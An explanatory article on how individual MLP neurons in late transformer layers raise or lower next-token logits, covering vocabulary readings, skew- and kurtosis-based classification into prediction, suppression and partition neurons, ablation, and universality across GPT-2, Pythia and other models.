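# Prediction, suppression and erasure neurons in late transformer layers

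## How a single neuron changes the next-token prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Nearly all such models today are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers, each containing thousands of small units called neurons. For some neurons, mostly in the later layers, researchers can estimate the effect on the prediction from the neuron's weights alone. Some of these neurons raise the scores of a recognisable set of continuations, such as years. Others lower the scores of such a set, and some late layers partly reverse predictions that earlier layers have built up. The evidence that this lowering happens is fairly good for a handful of models, most of them small by present standards, but the evidence on what it achieves is much weaker.

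### From text to probabilities

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix maps each token to a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,024 in GPT-2 medium. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

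A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings information to a position from the positions before it. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model from the Chinchilla family, write the update as

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

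where $z^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of attention and $m^{l}$ the output of the MLP layer. Nothing in this scheme overwrites anything. A late layer can undo the work of an early one only by adding a vector that points the other way.

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, then turns it into scores. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. The softmax function converts the logits $\ell$ into probabilities that sum to one:

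$$p_w = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, which is called weight tying and saves parameters. The drawback is that one matrix has to both represent input tokens and distinguish between output tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that the second role dominates.

Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the training text. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the tokens it gives a probability of 70% do come next.

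### A neuron's share of the logits

An MLP layer looks like a single operation on a vector, but its output is a sum with one term per neuron. In the notation of Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, slightly rearranged:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_{out}^{j} + b_{out}, \qquad a_j(x) = \sigma(w_{in}^{j} \cdot x + b_{in}^{j})$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual stream and $j$ runs over the neurons of the layer, 4,096 of them in GPT-2 medium. The input weights $w_{in}$ determine when the neuron activates. The neuron then adds its output weights $w_{out}$, scaled by the activation $a_j$, to the residual stream. The two $b$ terms are constants. The function $\sigma$ leaves positive values almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero, so a GPT-2 neuron mostly either adds its output weights or does very little.

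Many newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives the neuron's activation as $\sigma(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)$. The layer's output is still a sum over neurons, but the second factor can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output weights instead of adding them. The same neuron can therefore raise a set of tokens in one context and lower it in another, so a description such as "raises years" is incomplete without the sign of the activation.

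From here it is a short step to the logits. The final residual stream is the token's embedding plus everything the layers added, so it contains the term $a_j w_{out}^{j}$ for every neuron. Normalisation divides the whole vector by a scale $s$. (It also applies some learned gains, and in GPT-2 subtracts a mean, both of which one can fold into the weights beforehand.) If $s$ stays fixed, the unembedding acts on each term separately, and neuron $j$ contributes

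$$\frac{a_j}{s}\; W_U w_{out}^{j}$$

to the logits. The fraction in front is a single number that applies to all tokens alike. All the information about which tokens go up and which go down sits in $W_U w_{out}$, a list with one entry per vocabulary token. That list is the vocabulary reading of the neuron, and computing it requires no text at all, only the weights. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, made this separation explicit: they call each entry of the list a static score and the activation a dynamic coefficient.

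### Why only differences between logits count

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and has just processed "She was born in". The table gives its logits and probabilities, followed by three changes to them.

| | 1970 | London | the | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits at the start | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 53.4% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| Logits with 3 added to each | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
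| Probabilities | 53.4% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| Logits after neuron A lowers "1970" by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 29.7% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 10.9% |
| Logits after neuron B raises the other three by 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Probabilities | 29.7% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 10.9% |

Adding 3 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^3$, which cancels. For the same reason, neurons A and B have exactly the same effect on the prediction, although one seems to suppress a year and the other to promote everything else. To remove this ambiguity, researchers subtract the average. McGrath and colleagues centre the logits before they measure anything, and Gurnee and colleagues centre the unembedding matrix. After centring, A and B both have an effect of −0.75 on "1970" and +0.25 on each of the other tokens. With 50,257 tokens instead of four, lowering one token's logit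 by 1 gives a centred effect of almost exactly −1 on that token and almost exactly 0 on every other, so it is natural to say that the neuron lowers that token, although this description still depends on a convention about where to put zero.

There is a second trap. Let a neuron add 2 to "1970" and 0.5 to "London". London's logit has gone up, but its probability falls from 19.7% to about 7%, because "1970" has gone up more. In general, if a neuron adds $s_w$ to the logit of token $w$, the new probability is

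$$p'_w = \frac{p_w\, e^{s_w}}{\sum_u p_u\, e^{s_u}}$$

and $w$ gains only if $e^{s_w}$ exceeds the average of $e^{s_u}$ over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. Geva and colleagues put it more simply, that a positive score increases a token's probability and a negative one decreases it. As a rule of thumb this works when the likely tokens receive scores near zero. It isn't true in general.

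### Ablation, direct effects and total effects

The vocabulary reading is calculated from weights, and researchers usually test such calculations by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative while the model runs and seeing what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some unrelated text. Zero is the simplest choice, but it may put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers with outputs from 15 other prompts. Individual replacements gave noisy results, but when averaged, the layer's own contribution to the top token dropped to about zero. Researchers can replace a single neuron's activation in the same way, or fix it at a chosen value and measure how the prediction changes.

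The effect of ablating a neuron depends on whether the rest of the network can respond. The direct effect is the change in the logits when every other component keeps its output from the intact run, so that the neuron influences the prediction only through its own addition to the residual stream. The total effect is the change when all later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit of "1970", and a later layer responds to that addition by subtracting 1.5. Setting the neuron to zero then has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of −0.5. With the scale $s$ held fixed, the direct effect of setting a neuron to zero is exactly the negative of the contribution derived above, which is the vocabulary reading multiplied by the activation and divided by $s$. McGrath and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for whole layers. The vocabulary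 reading therefore describes direct effects, and it describes total effects only where later components respond little to the ablation.

### Where the reading holds

No later layers can react to a neuron in the last MLP layer. Only normalisation and the unembedding follow, and the other neurons in that layer can't react either, because they compute their activations from the same input. The remaining complication is the scale $s$, which depends on the whole final vector, including what the neuron itself adds. This matters little for most neurons, but a few with large output weights change the model's confidence mainly through $s$. Geva and colleagues tested how much normalisation affects this reading of a neuron's output weights across all layers of GPT-2. They compared each neuron's top 30 tokens with and without normalising its output weights, and found an average overlap of 64.5%, against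 almost none for random vectors. This suggests that normalisation changes the exact list of tokens but preserves its themes.

In earlier layers, the vocabulary reading covers less of what a neuron does. Across 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers of their Chinchilla model had large total effects but almost no direct ones, while ablating very late layers had only direct effects. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, made a similar measurement for individual neurons in three 405-million-parameter models they had trained themselves. Only about one neuron in twelve moved the logits by more than their threshold, a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Most of the others influenced later layers instead. Their contributions also weakened along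 the way. Four layers later, about three fifths remained of what simple addition along the residual stream would predict, and twelve layers later, a fifth. The one-in-twelve figure is not the share of neurons that matter to the output, because the threshold is a choice and many smaller effects can add up. But it suggests how much a study leaves out if it looks only at vocabulary readings.

A reading can also look clean but be incomplete. Avrahamy and colleagues worked on layers 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B because the residual stream there already lines up well with the unembedding, which makes readings intelligible. However, the model has about ten more layers after layer 22, and these can still alter the result. The researchers also stress that most neurons mix several unrelated concepts, so the top of a typical reading is a mixture too. Their method is designed to separate these concepts.

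### The promotion view of 2022

Geva and colleagues started this line of work by claiming that the output weights of single neurons often represent concepts a person can recognise, and that MLP layers build predictions mainly by promoting the right tokens rather than eliminating the wrong ones.

For the first claim, they sampled ten neurons per layer from the 12-layer GPT-2 and from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens in each vocabulary reading and marked any pattern shared by at least four of those tokens. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were about 37% and 16%.

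The second claim rests on 2,000 examples from held-out Wikipedia text, run through the Wikipedia model and a larger, 24-layer GPT-2. At each MLP layer, the authors took the ten neurons that contributed most. They compared events in which the model's final prediction reached first place and stayed there with events in which the top-ranked token lost first place. In GPT-2, the strongest of the ten pushes averaged 8.5 for the rising token and 4.0 for the falling one, and the mean pushes were 1.3 and 0.1. Since the falling token's mean push was almost zero, they argued that it must have lost first place because other tokens overtook it.

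To back this up, they picked ten neurons whose readings contained words such as "safe" and "thank" and kept them active while GPT-2 continued prompts known to produce toxic text. Toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, with some loss of fluency. This is good evidence that single neurons can make tokens more likely, but the experiment didn't test whether other neurons make them less likely.

The paper has large gaps on that question. The annotators saw only the top 30 tokens of each reading, so a neuron whose clearest effect was at the bottom of the list would have looked like noise. The scores are also raw dot products with no average subtracted, so a score of zero is not neutral. And a mean near zero can result from strong pushes that cancel. The most negative of the ten pushes averaged −3.6 for the falling token, and −4.9 even for the token rising to the top.

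The claim fits the last layers worst. Geva and colleagues report that from layer 23 of 24 in GPT-2, and from layer 14 of 16 in the Wikipedia model, some of the strongest neurons strongly push down the leading candidate. They traced these extreme scores to small groups making up 1.7% and 1.1% of the neurons, some of which raise rare tokens, and suggested that such neurons pass along an already settled prediction without reordering it. Their count of tokens reaching the top excluded the final layer, where about a third of GPT-2's predictions settle.

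Gurnee and colleagues found many suppression neurons near the end of GPT-2 medium and proposed that late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) describes both processes in questions that have several right answers. The MLP layers promote all of the answers, and deeper MLP layers also suppress those the model has already given.

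## Telling prediction, suppression and partition neurons apart

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, each with a vocabulary reading of 50,257 entries, which is too much to read through. Gurnee and colleagues therefore sorted neurons by the shape of a histogram showing how many tokens receive each effect. A random output vector gives roughly a bell curve around zero. A prediction neuron also has a small group of tokens far to the right, which it raises while leaving most others roughly unchanged. A suppression neuron has such a group far to the left, which it lowers. A partition neuron spreads out the whole vocabulary, with one large part above zero and the rest below.

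Under the paper's definitions, the tokens that a prediction or suppression neuron affects must also form a coherent set, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. A computer can quickly measure the shape of a histogram, but judging whether the tokens belong together requires considering what they mean. Many of the problems with these labels come from relying on the histogram's shape without checking whether the tokens are related in meaning.

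### Variance, skew and kurtosis

Let $e_w$ be a neuron's effect on token $w$, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $\mu$ the average effect. Three numbers then describe the shape:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_w (e_w-\mu)^2, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_w \left(\frac{e_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_w \left(\frac{e_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how far apart the neuron pushes tokens overall. Skew uses cubes, which keep their sign and magnify large deviations, so it is negative when the most extreme tokens lie mostly below the average and positive when they lie mostly above. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, which are never negative and magnify large deviations even more. It is high when a few tokens lie very far out, on either side. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. (Some authors subtract the 3 and report "excess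 kurtosis", which is a common source of confusion when comparing papers.)

For example, a neuron might lower 10 tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000 by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. The average effect is −0.01 and the variance is 0.0099, so $\sigma$ is about 0.0995. Each lowered token is 0.99, or 9.95 standard deviations, below the average, and each of the others is 0.1 standard deviations above it. The lowered tokens are 1% of the vocabulary, so they contribute 0.01 × (−9.95)³, or about −9.8, to the skew and 0.01 × 9.95⁴, or about 98, to the kurtosis. The other 990 tokens contribute almost nothing to either. The table compares this neuron with its mirror image and with a neuron that splits the vocabulary in half.

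| Effect on 1,000 tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lowered by 1, the rest unchanged | 0.0099 | −9.8 | 98 | suppression |
| 10 raised by 1, the rest unchanged | 0.0099 | +9.8 | 98 | prediction |
| 500 raised by 1, 500 lowered by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | partition |

High kurtosis picks out neurons that strongly affect a small set of tokens, and the sign of the skew separates prediction from suppression. Kurtosis is at least 1 plus the square of the skew, so a strongly skewed reading must also have high kurtosis, though a reading can have high kurtosis without being skewed.

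Low kurtosis is a poor test for partition neurons when the two groups overlap. The even split has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. But if each group is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are at +1 and −1, the kurtosis is 2.5, which is hard to tell from the 3 of a single bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues use high variance instead, though one very wide bell curve also has high variance without dividing the vocabulary into natural groups.

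### Three neurons in GPT-2 medium

The paper illustrates the types with three neurons from the same GPT-2 medium model. The prediction neuron raises the logits of integer tokens between 1700 and 2050. The authors call these years, which is surely right for most uses, although "1850" can also be a price or a distance. The suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. This set is defined by spelling and includes both the bare parenthesis and tokens that combine it with other characters.

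The partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest. GPT-2's vocabulary contains many words in two versions, one with a leading space for starting a new word and one without for continuing a word. The neuron therefore favours starting a new word over extending the current one or adding punctuation. It affects nearly every token, and no small group is affected much more than the others.

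The same paper shows a neuron that lowers the logits of integer tokens from 1700 to 2050, the opposite effect to its example of a prediction neuron. Several prediction and suppression neurons can affect the same set of tokens, so "the year neuron" would be a misleading name for any of them.

### Cosine similarity and the cut-offs

To compare neurons across a whole model, Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics on cosine similarities instead of raw products. If $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding for token $w$, the cosine similarity is

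$$\cos(w_{out}, u_w) = \frac{w_{out}\cdot u_w}{\lVert w_{out}\rVert\,\lVert u_w\rVert}$$

which lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors. Dividing by the length of $w_{out}$ rescales the whole reading by one number. Skew and kurtosis stay the same, and the variance becomes comparable between neurons with long and short output weights.

Dividing by the length of $u_w$ has a larger effect, because that length differs from token to token. A token with an unusually long row receives a large raw effect from many neurons, so a heavy tail could reflect row length more than anything specific to one neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the raw product to search for high-kurtosis directions near a neuron's weights. They had to exclude "glitch tokens", poorly trained tokens whose vectors have extreme lengths, because these skewed the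 search. Cosine similarity removes the influence of length, but it no longer measures the neuron's effect on the logits, because the neuron can change the logits of two tokens with equal cosines by quite different amounts.

There is no natural cutoff for calling a reading heavy-tailed. Gurnee and colleagues selected neurons with a kurtosis above 10 for some of their plots. If a neuron moves one set of tokens by an equal amount and leaves the rest unchanged, as in the table, its kurtosis is 10 when the set contains about 8% of the vocabulary, or about 4,200 tokens in GPT-2. Real readings have a noisy background, which makes the cutoff harder to reach. If the background follows a bell curve, a set of 250 tokens out of 50,000 has to lie about seven background standard deviations from the background mean to reach a kurtosis of 10.

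In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) used a very different cut-off for OLMo-7B, a gated model. They fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000, which set the variance cut-off at 0.0007. They then raised the kurtosis cut-off until none of these neurons also qualified as prediction or suppression neurons, reaching an excess kurtosis of about 231. Without noise, a neuron can reach that value only if the set of tokens it promotes or suppresses is smaller than about 0.4% of the vocabulary. This gave 1,319 prediction and 410 suppression neurons, so the three types together made up less than 1% of the model's 352,256 neurons. The split between prediction and suppression is less certain than the total, because gated neurons can have negative activations and Gerstner and Schütze had to guess the usual sign from the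 weights, a step they call "not very trustworthy".

The counts therefore depend partly on the researchers' choices, and the count of 1,000 partition neurons depends entirely on them. The cut-offs also don't carry over from one model to another. A randomly oriented vector has an average squared cosine of one divided by the number of dimensions. For OLMo-7B, with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.00024, roughly a third of the variance cut-off. For GPT-2 medium, with 1,024, it is about 0.001, so a typical random vector would pass. These limits matter because the classification is still in use. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to newer models, including some that run the same block of layers several times.

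### Where the statistics mislead

Shuffling the tokens in a reading leaves all three statistics unchanged, so lowering ten tokens for years by 1 looks the same as lowering ten unrelated word fragments by 1. Rare tokens are a particular worry, since Geva and colleagues had already found that some neurons with extreme scores raise rare tokens. Cosine similarity helps if those tokens stand out only because their vectors are long. If their vectors also point in similar directions, a neuron aligned with them will still have a heavy tail.

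Still, there is some evidence that kurtosis tracks coherence. Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons from Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier research had linked to single concepts, and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. Half of the concept neurons had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. However, if concept neurons are rare, most neurons with a kurtosis that high could still be something else. The concept neurons were also already known to have clean readings, which makes their high kurtosis less surprising.

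Skew may not classify a neuron with tails on both sides. Suppose a neuron lowers 10 of the 1,000 tokens by 1 and raises another 10 by 1. The kurtosis is 50 but the skew is 0, so it is neither a prediction nor a suppression neuron, although it might favour one small set over another. The sign of the skew can also differ from the direction in which most of the affected tokens move. If the neuron lowers 10 related tokens by 1 and raises a single stray token by 3, the skew is +6.7, because 3 cubed is 27, which outweighs the total of 10 from the lowered tokens. By these statistics, this is a prediction neuron, but a person reading the list of tokens would probably call it a suppression neuron with one odd entry.

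Mixing more concepts also lowers the kurtosis. If a neuron raises five sets of ten tokens and lowers another five, all by 1, its kurtosis is exactly 10, which only just reaches the cut-off even if each set is coherent. Noise in its effects on other tokens would put it below the cut-off, so a low kurtosis isn't evidence that a neuron has nothing to do with particular tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues built their method on this possibility. They split output weights into components with high kurtosis, then asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to describe the weights in words, with and without one component. Removing a component cut the frequency of its own tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different one made them slightly more frequent.

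If a neuron lowers every token by the same amount, centring correctly turns its reading into a row of zeros, and skew and kurtosis are undefined because $\sigma$ is zero. If it lowers 990 tokens by 1 and spares 10, its statistics are identical to those of a neuron that raises 10 tokens by 1, as they should be, since the two are as interchangeable as neurons A and B in the four-token example. With cosines, one has to centre the unembedding before dividing by the lengths of its rows, since a shift common to all tokens would otherwise become a different number for each.

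### Testing whether the tokens belong together

To check coherence, one has to look at the tokens themselves. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests, each of which labels tokens as having or lacking a property, such as containing a digit or being in capitals. They designed the tests to explain when neurons activate, and then applied them to vocabulary readings. For a reading $e$ and a yes-or-no property $y$, the score is the reduction in variance

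$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(e\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(e\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(e)}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of tokens that have the property. The numerator is the variance left over inside the two groups. A score of 1 means that the property explains every difference in the reading, and a score of 0 means that it explains none.

In the example with 10 lowered tokens out of 1,000, a property that covers exactly those 10 scores 1. A property that covers them plus 10 unaffected tokens scores about 0.5, as does one that covers only half of them. A property shared by 10 other tokens scores 0.0001. Kurtosis cannot tell these cases apart. The test also works for partition neurons. The property "begins with a space" scores high if it matches the division of the vocabulary, whereas a wide bell curve with no natural groups scores low on every property.

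High scores are harder to reach in real readings. In the earlier example, 250 of 50,000 tokens lie seven standard deviations from a bell-shaped background. Even a property that matches those 250 perfectly scores only about 0.2, because the small fluctuations of the other 49,750 tokens make up most of the variance. A very clear neuron can therefore have a modest score, and using one threshold for sets of all sizes would favour large sets.

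The tests also cover only properties that somebody thought to write down. Spelling is easy to code, and grammar is fairly easy with standard software, but meaning is much harder. Gurnee and colleagues, who studied what makes neurons activate, acknowledged that their topic labels left many interpretable neurons undiscovered. A failed test may therefore mean either that the tokens are unrelated or that the list lacked the right property. This may matter less for neurons with very high kurtosis, because their token sets can be tiny. Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons, most of them picked for very high kurtosis, and each neuron's strongest tokens were forms of a single word, such as "review" and "Review" or "again" and "Again". They warn that they had picked neurons they expected to be interpretable.

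### From a clean reading to an effect on text

A neuron with a coherent set and a kurtosis of 100 may still have very little effect on the model's predictions. Multiplying a reading by 0.001 leaves its skew and kurtosis unchanged, and cosine similarity removes the vector lengths that partly determine the size of the effect. The statistics also leave out activation, so a neuron that activates on one token in 100,000 gets the same label as one that activates all the time. Rare activation may be common among neurons with clean readings. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that recur across separately trained models tend to activate rarely, and that almost all of the recurring neurons in later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

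The effect also depends on how likely the tokens were beforehand. Lowering a token's logit by 1 reduces its probability from 50% to 27% if it started at 50%, but only to 0.04% if it started at 0.1%. The statistics weight every vocabulary entry equally, so "the" counts no more than a rare fragment. A single token would have to lie nearly 25 standard deviations from the rest to bring the kurtosis to 10 in GPT-2. A neuron that greatly changes the logit of one very common word could therefore go unlabelled, while one that changes the logits of a few hundred obscure tokens qualifies.

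Measuring how much a neuron matters requires running the model on text. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes neurons in a model's late layers that push against the correct verb form, singular or plural. One has an average activation of 1.36 after plural subjects and practically zero after singular ones, so it is clear when it fires and which form it pushes against. The gap in favour of the correct form was initially 3.48. Replacing one such neuron's activation with its average widened the gap by 2.7% to 7.0%, depending on the neuron, which is a small effect in the direction expected of suppression neurons.

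However, a small effect from removing one neuron doesn't show that the neuron is unimportant, because ablating neurons one at a time can understate their combined effect. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies six neurons, spread over six layers, that support a model's use of the article "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six changes the predictions about as much as removing nearly every MLP neuron in those layers. Removing six random neurons barely changes most predictions. The paper compares the six "an" neurons to a redundant voting system. They weren't selected by kurtosis or skew, so the result doesn't directly test the three types.

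An earlier experiment by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, supports the same conclusion for prediction and suppression neurons themselves. They first chose the set of tokens ending in "-ing", then ranked neurons by how much the effect of their output weights on these tokens differs from the effect on other tokens. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations of 32 such neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". No single neuron did as well as a group of the best ones, and some groups were more accurate than the model's own top prediction. However, these classifiers measure how much the activations reveal about the next token, not how much the neurons change its logit, so they cannot replace ablation.

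## Where these neurons sit, across seeds, models and training

The neuron that raises the probability of years and the one that lowers the probability of open parentheses come from the same GPT-2 medium model. A second model trained on the same text from different random starting weights would make similar predictions, but its final weights would differ, and it might not contain either neuron.

A neuron can be "universal" in two senses. It can have a counterpart in another model that activates on the same inputs, or it can be part of a pattern in the output weights that both models share, such as many suppression neurons in the last layers. Two models can share such a pattern even if no individual neuron has a counterpart. For example, each could have 300 suppression neurons in its final layer, but one model's neurons could lower different tokens in different contexts than the other's.

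### Matching neurons by their activations

To test the first sense, Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 medium models, labelled a to e, with the same architecture and training text but different random seeds. They ran all five on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and compared the activations of every neuron in model a with those of every neuron in the other four. The measure was the Pearson correlation:

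$$\rho_{i,j} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i-\mu_i)(v^j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $v^i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at each token, $\mu_i$ is its mean and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means two neurons rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relation. A neuron's best match in another model is the neuron there most correlated with it.

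A high correlation with the best match is weaker evidence of a counterpart than it seems, because it is the highest of 98,304 correlations. Two neurons may also correlate because both partly reflect something any language model must represent, such as whether the text is computer code. To allow for this, the researchers built a baseline by multiplying the activations in each layer of the other model by a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation. Each "neuron" in the rotated layer is a random mixture of all the real ones in that layer, so the layer holds much the same information but its individual units have no special meaning. If a neuron in model a matches one of these mixtures as well as it matches any real neuron, its correlation with the real neuron is not evidence of a counterpart.

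The excess correlation is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the four other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m\in\{b,c,d,e\}}\left(\max_j \rho^{m}_{i,j} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{i,j}\right)$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a rotated neuron. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.85, and whose best rotated matches average 0.30, has an excess correlation of 0.55.

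In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons scored above 0.5, which is about 1.3% (the paper prints 1.23%). The paper acknowledges that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. The neurons above it match fairly consistently across the four models. On average, a neuron's best correlation was only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar. Matching neurons also tend to sit at similar depths.

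The same procedure found that 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model built for research. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, though they leave the question open. Size alone can't explain the differences, because Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small but has less than a third of its share.

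These percentages cover universal neurons of every kind, not just prediction and suppression neurons. The most common kind responds to one particular word or word fragment and is found mostly in the first two layers. Others track the position in the text or respond to the previous token. The later layers are the only ones where nearly all universal neurons are prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

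### When the matches appear in training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) follows five GPT-2 small models through training. It applies the same kind of test, on 5 million tokens of text, after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the full run). The table gives the percentage of neurons that counted as universal at three thresholds.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
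|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the share by almost four fifths, while tripling the training time increases it by about a fifth. Most of the matching therefore develops in the first quarter of training, before the first measurement, so the study doesn't show exactly when.

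The 5.71% at 300,000 steps and the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT-2 small don't conflict, because they were calculated differently. Nandan and colleagues compared model a with one other model at a time and then averaged the percentages. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's correlations first, which makes a neuron less likely to pass if it has a good match in only some of the models.

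More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The rate exceeded 90% in layers 10 and 11, near the end of the 12-layer model, and was lower in the middle layers. If these late neurons are mostly of the three types, as in Gurnee and colleagues' models, prediction and suppression neurons may take on their roles fairly early in training. However, the study doesn't sort universal neurons by their effect on the vocabulary. A neuron could also stay above the threshold while its best match changes.

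The ablation results are harder to interpret. When Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially, as measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). They report that zeroing all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, changed the predictions very little.

Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small would work almost as well without 95% of its MLP neurons. That would be surprising, particularly since Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons activate less often than the rest. The result should be independently replicated before anyone builds on it. The layer-by-layer results are also of limited use for understanding late neurons, because ablating universal neurons did far more damage in the first layer than in any other. Many neurons in that layer respond to particular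 input words, and every later layer depends on their output.

### The depth profile of output weights

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the second sense of "universal", which doesn't require matching neurons. They calculated the skew and kurtosis of every neuron's vocabulary readings in the five GPT-2 medium models and compared the results layer by layer. Prediction neurons became steadily more common after about the halfway point of the network. At the very end, the balance shifted abruptly to a much larger number of suppression neurons.

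The five models follow this profile closely, although only about one neuron in 80 has a clear counterpart in the other models. Training seems to determine the kinds of neurons at each depth more consistently than what each neuron responds to. But the five models share an architecture and a training set, so their agreement only shows that the profile doesn't depend on the random seed.

One possible cause was weight tying, GPT-2's use of one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding. Suppose the current token is "London". Its embedding $e$ is the starting value of the residual stream and, unless a later layer removes it, is still there at the end. In a tied model, the unembedding row for "London" is the same vector, so this leftover contributes

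$$\frac{e\cdot e}{s} = \frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{s}$$

to the logit of "London". This is always positive, so the model starts with a push towards repeating the current token, which is usually wrong. A late neuron that clears away leftover embeddings would lower the logits of those tokens and look like a suppression neuron, even if its role had little to do with weighing up possible continuations. Similarly, a neuron that adds information about an input word in the direction of its embedding would look as though it was predicting that word.

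Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found largely the same profile. These models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so removing an input embedding doesn't automatically lower the same token's logit. Tied embedding and unembedding matrices therefore can't be the whole explanation for the profile. Pythia also computes attention and the MLP in parallel, while GPT-2 computes them one after the other, so the profile isn't limited to models that compute them sequentially.

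### Other model families

Lad and colleagues applied the same classification to more models. The June 2025 revision of their study covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The text describes the same pattern in all 16, with prediction neurons appearing around the network's midpoint and suppression neurons outnumbering them near the end. However, the main plots of neuron counts include only 11 models, from GPT-2, Pythia and Phi.

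This gap matters because Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 have gated MLPs, so a neuron with a negatively skewed reading might be raising its tokens. The 11 models in the plots don't have this problem because none is gated. For the other five, one would first need to measure the usual sign of each neuron's activation.

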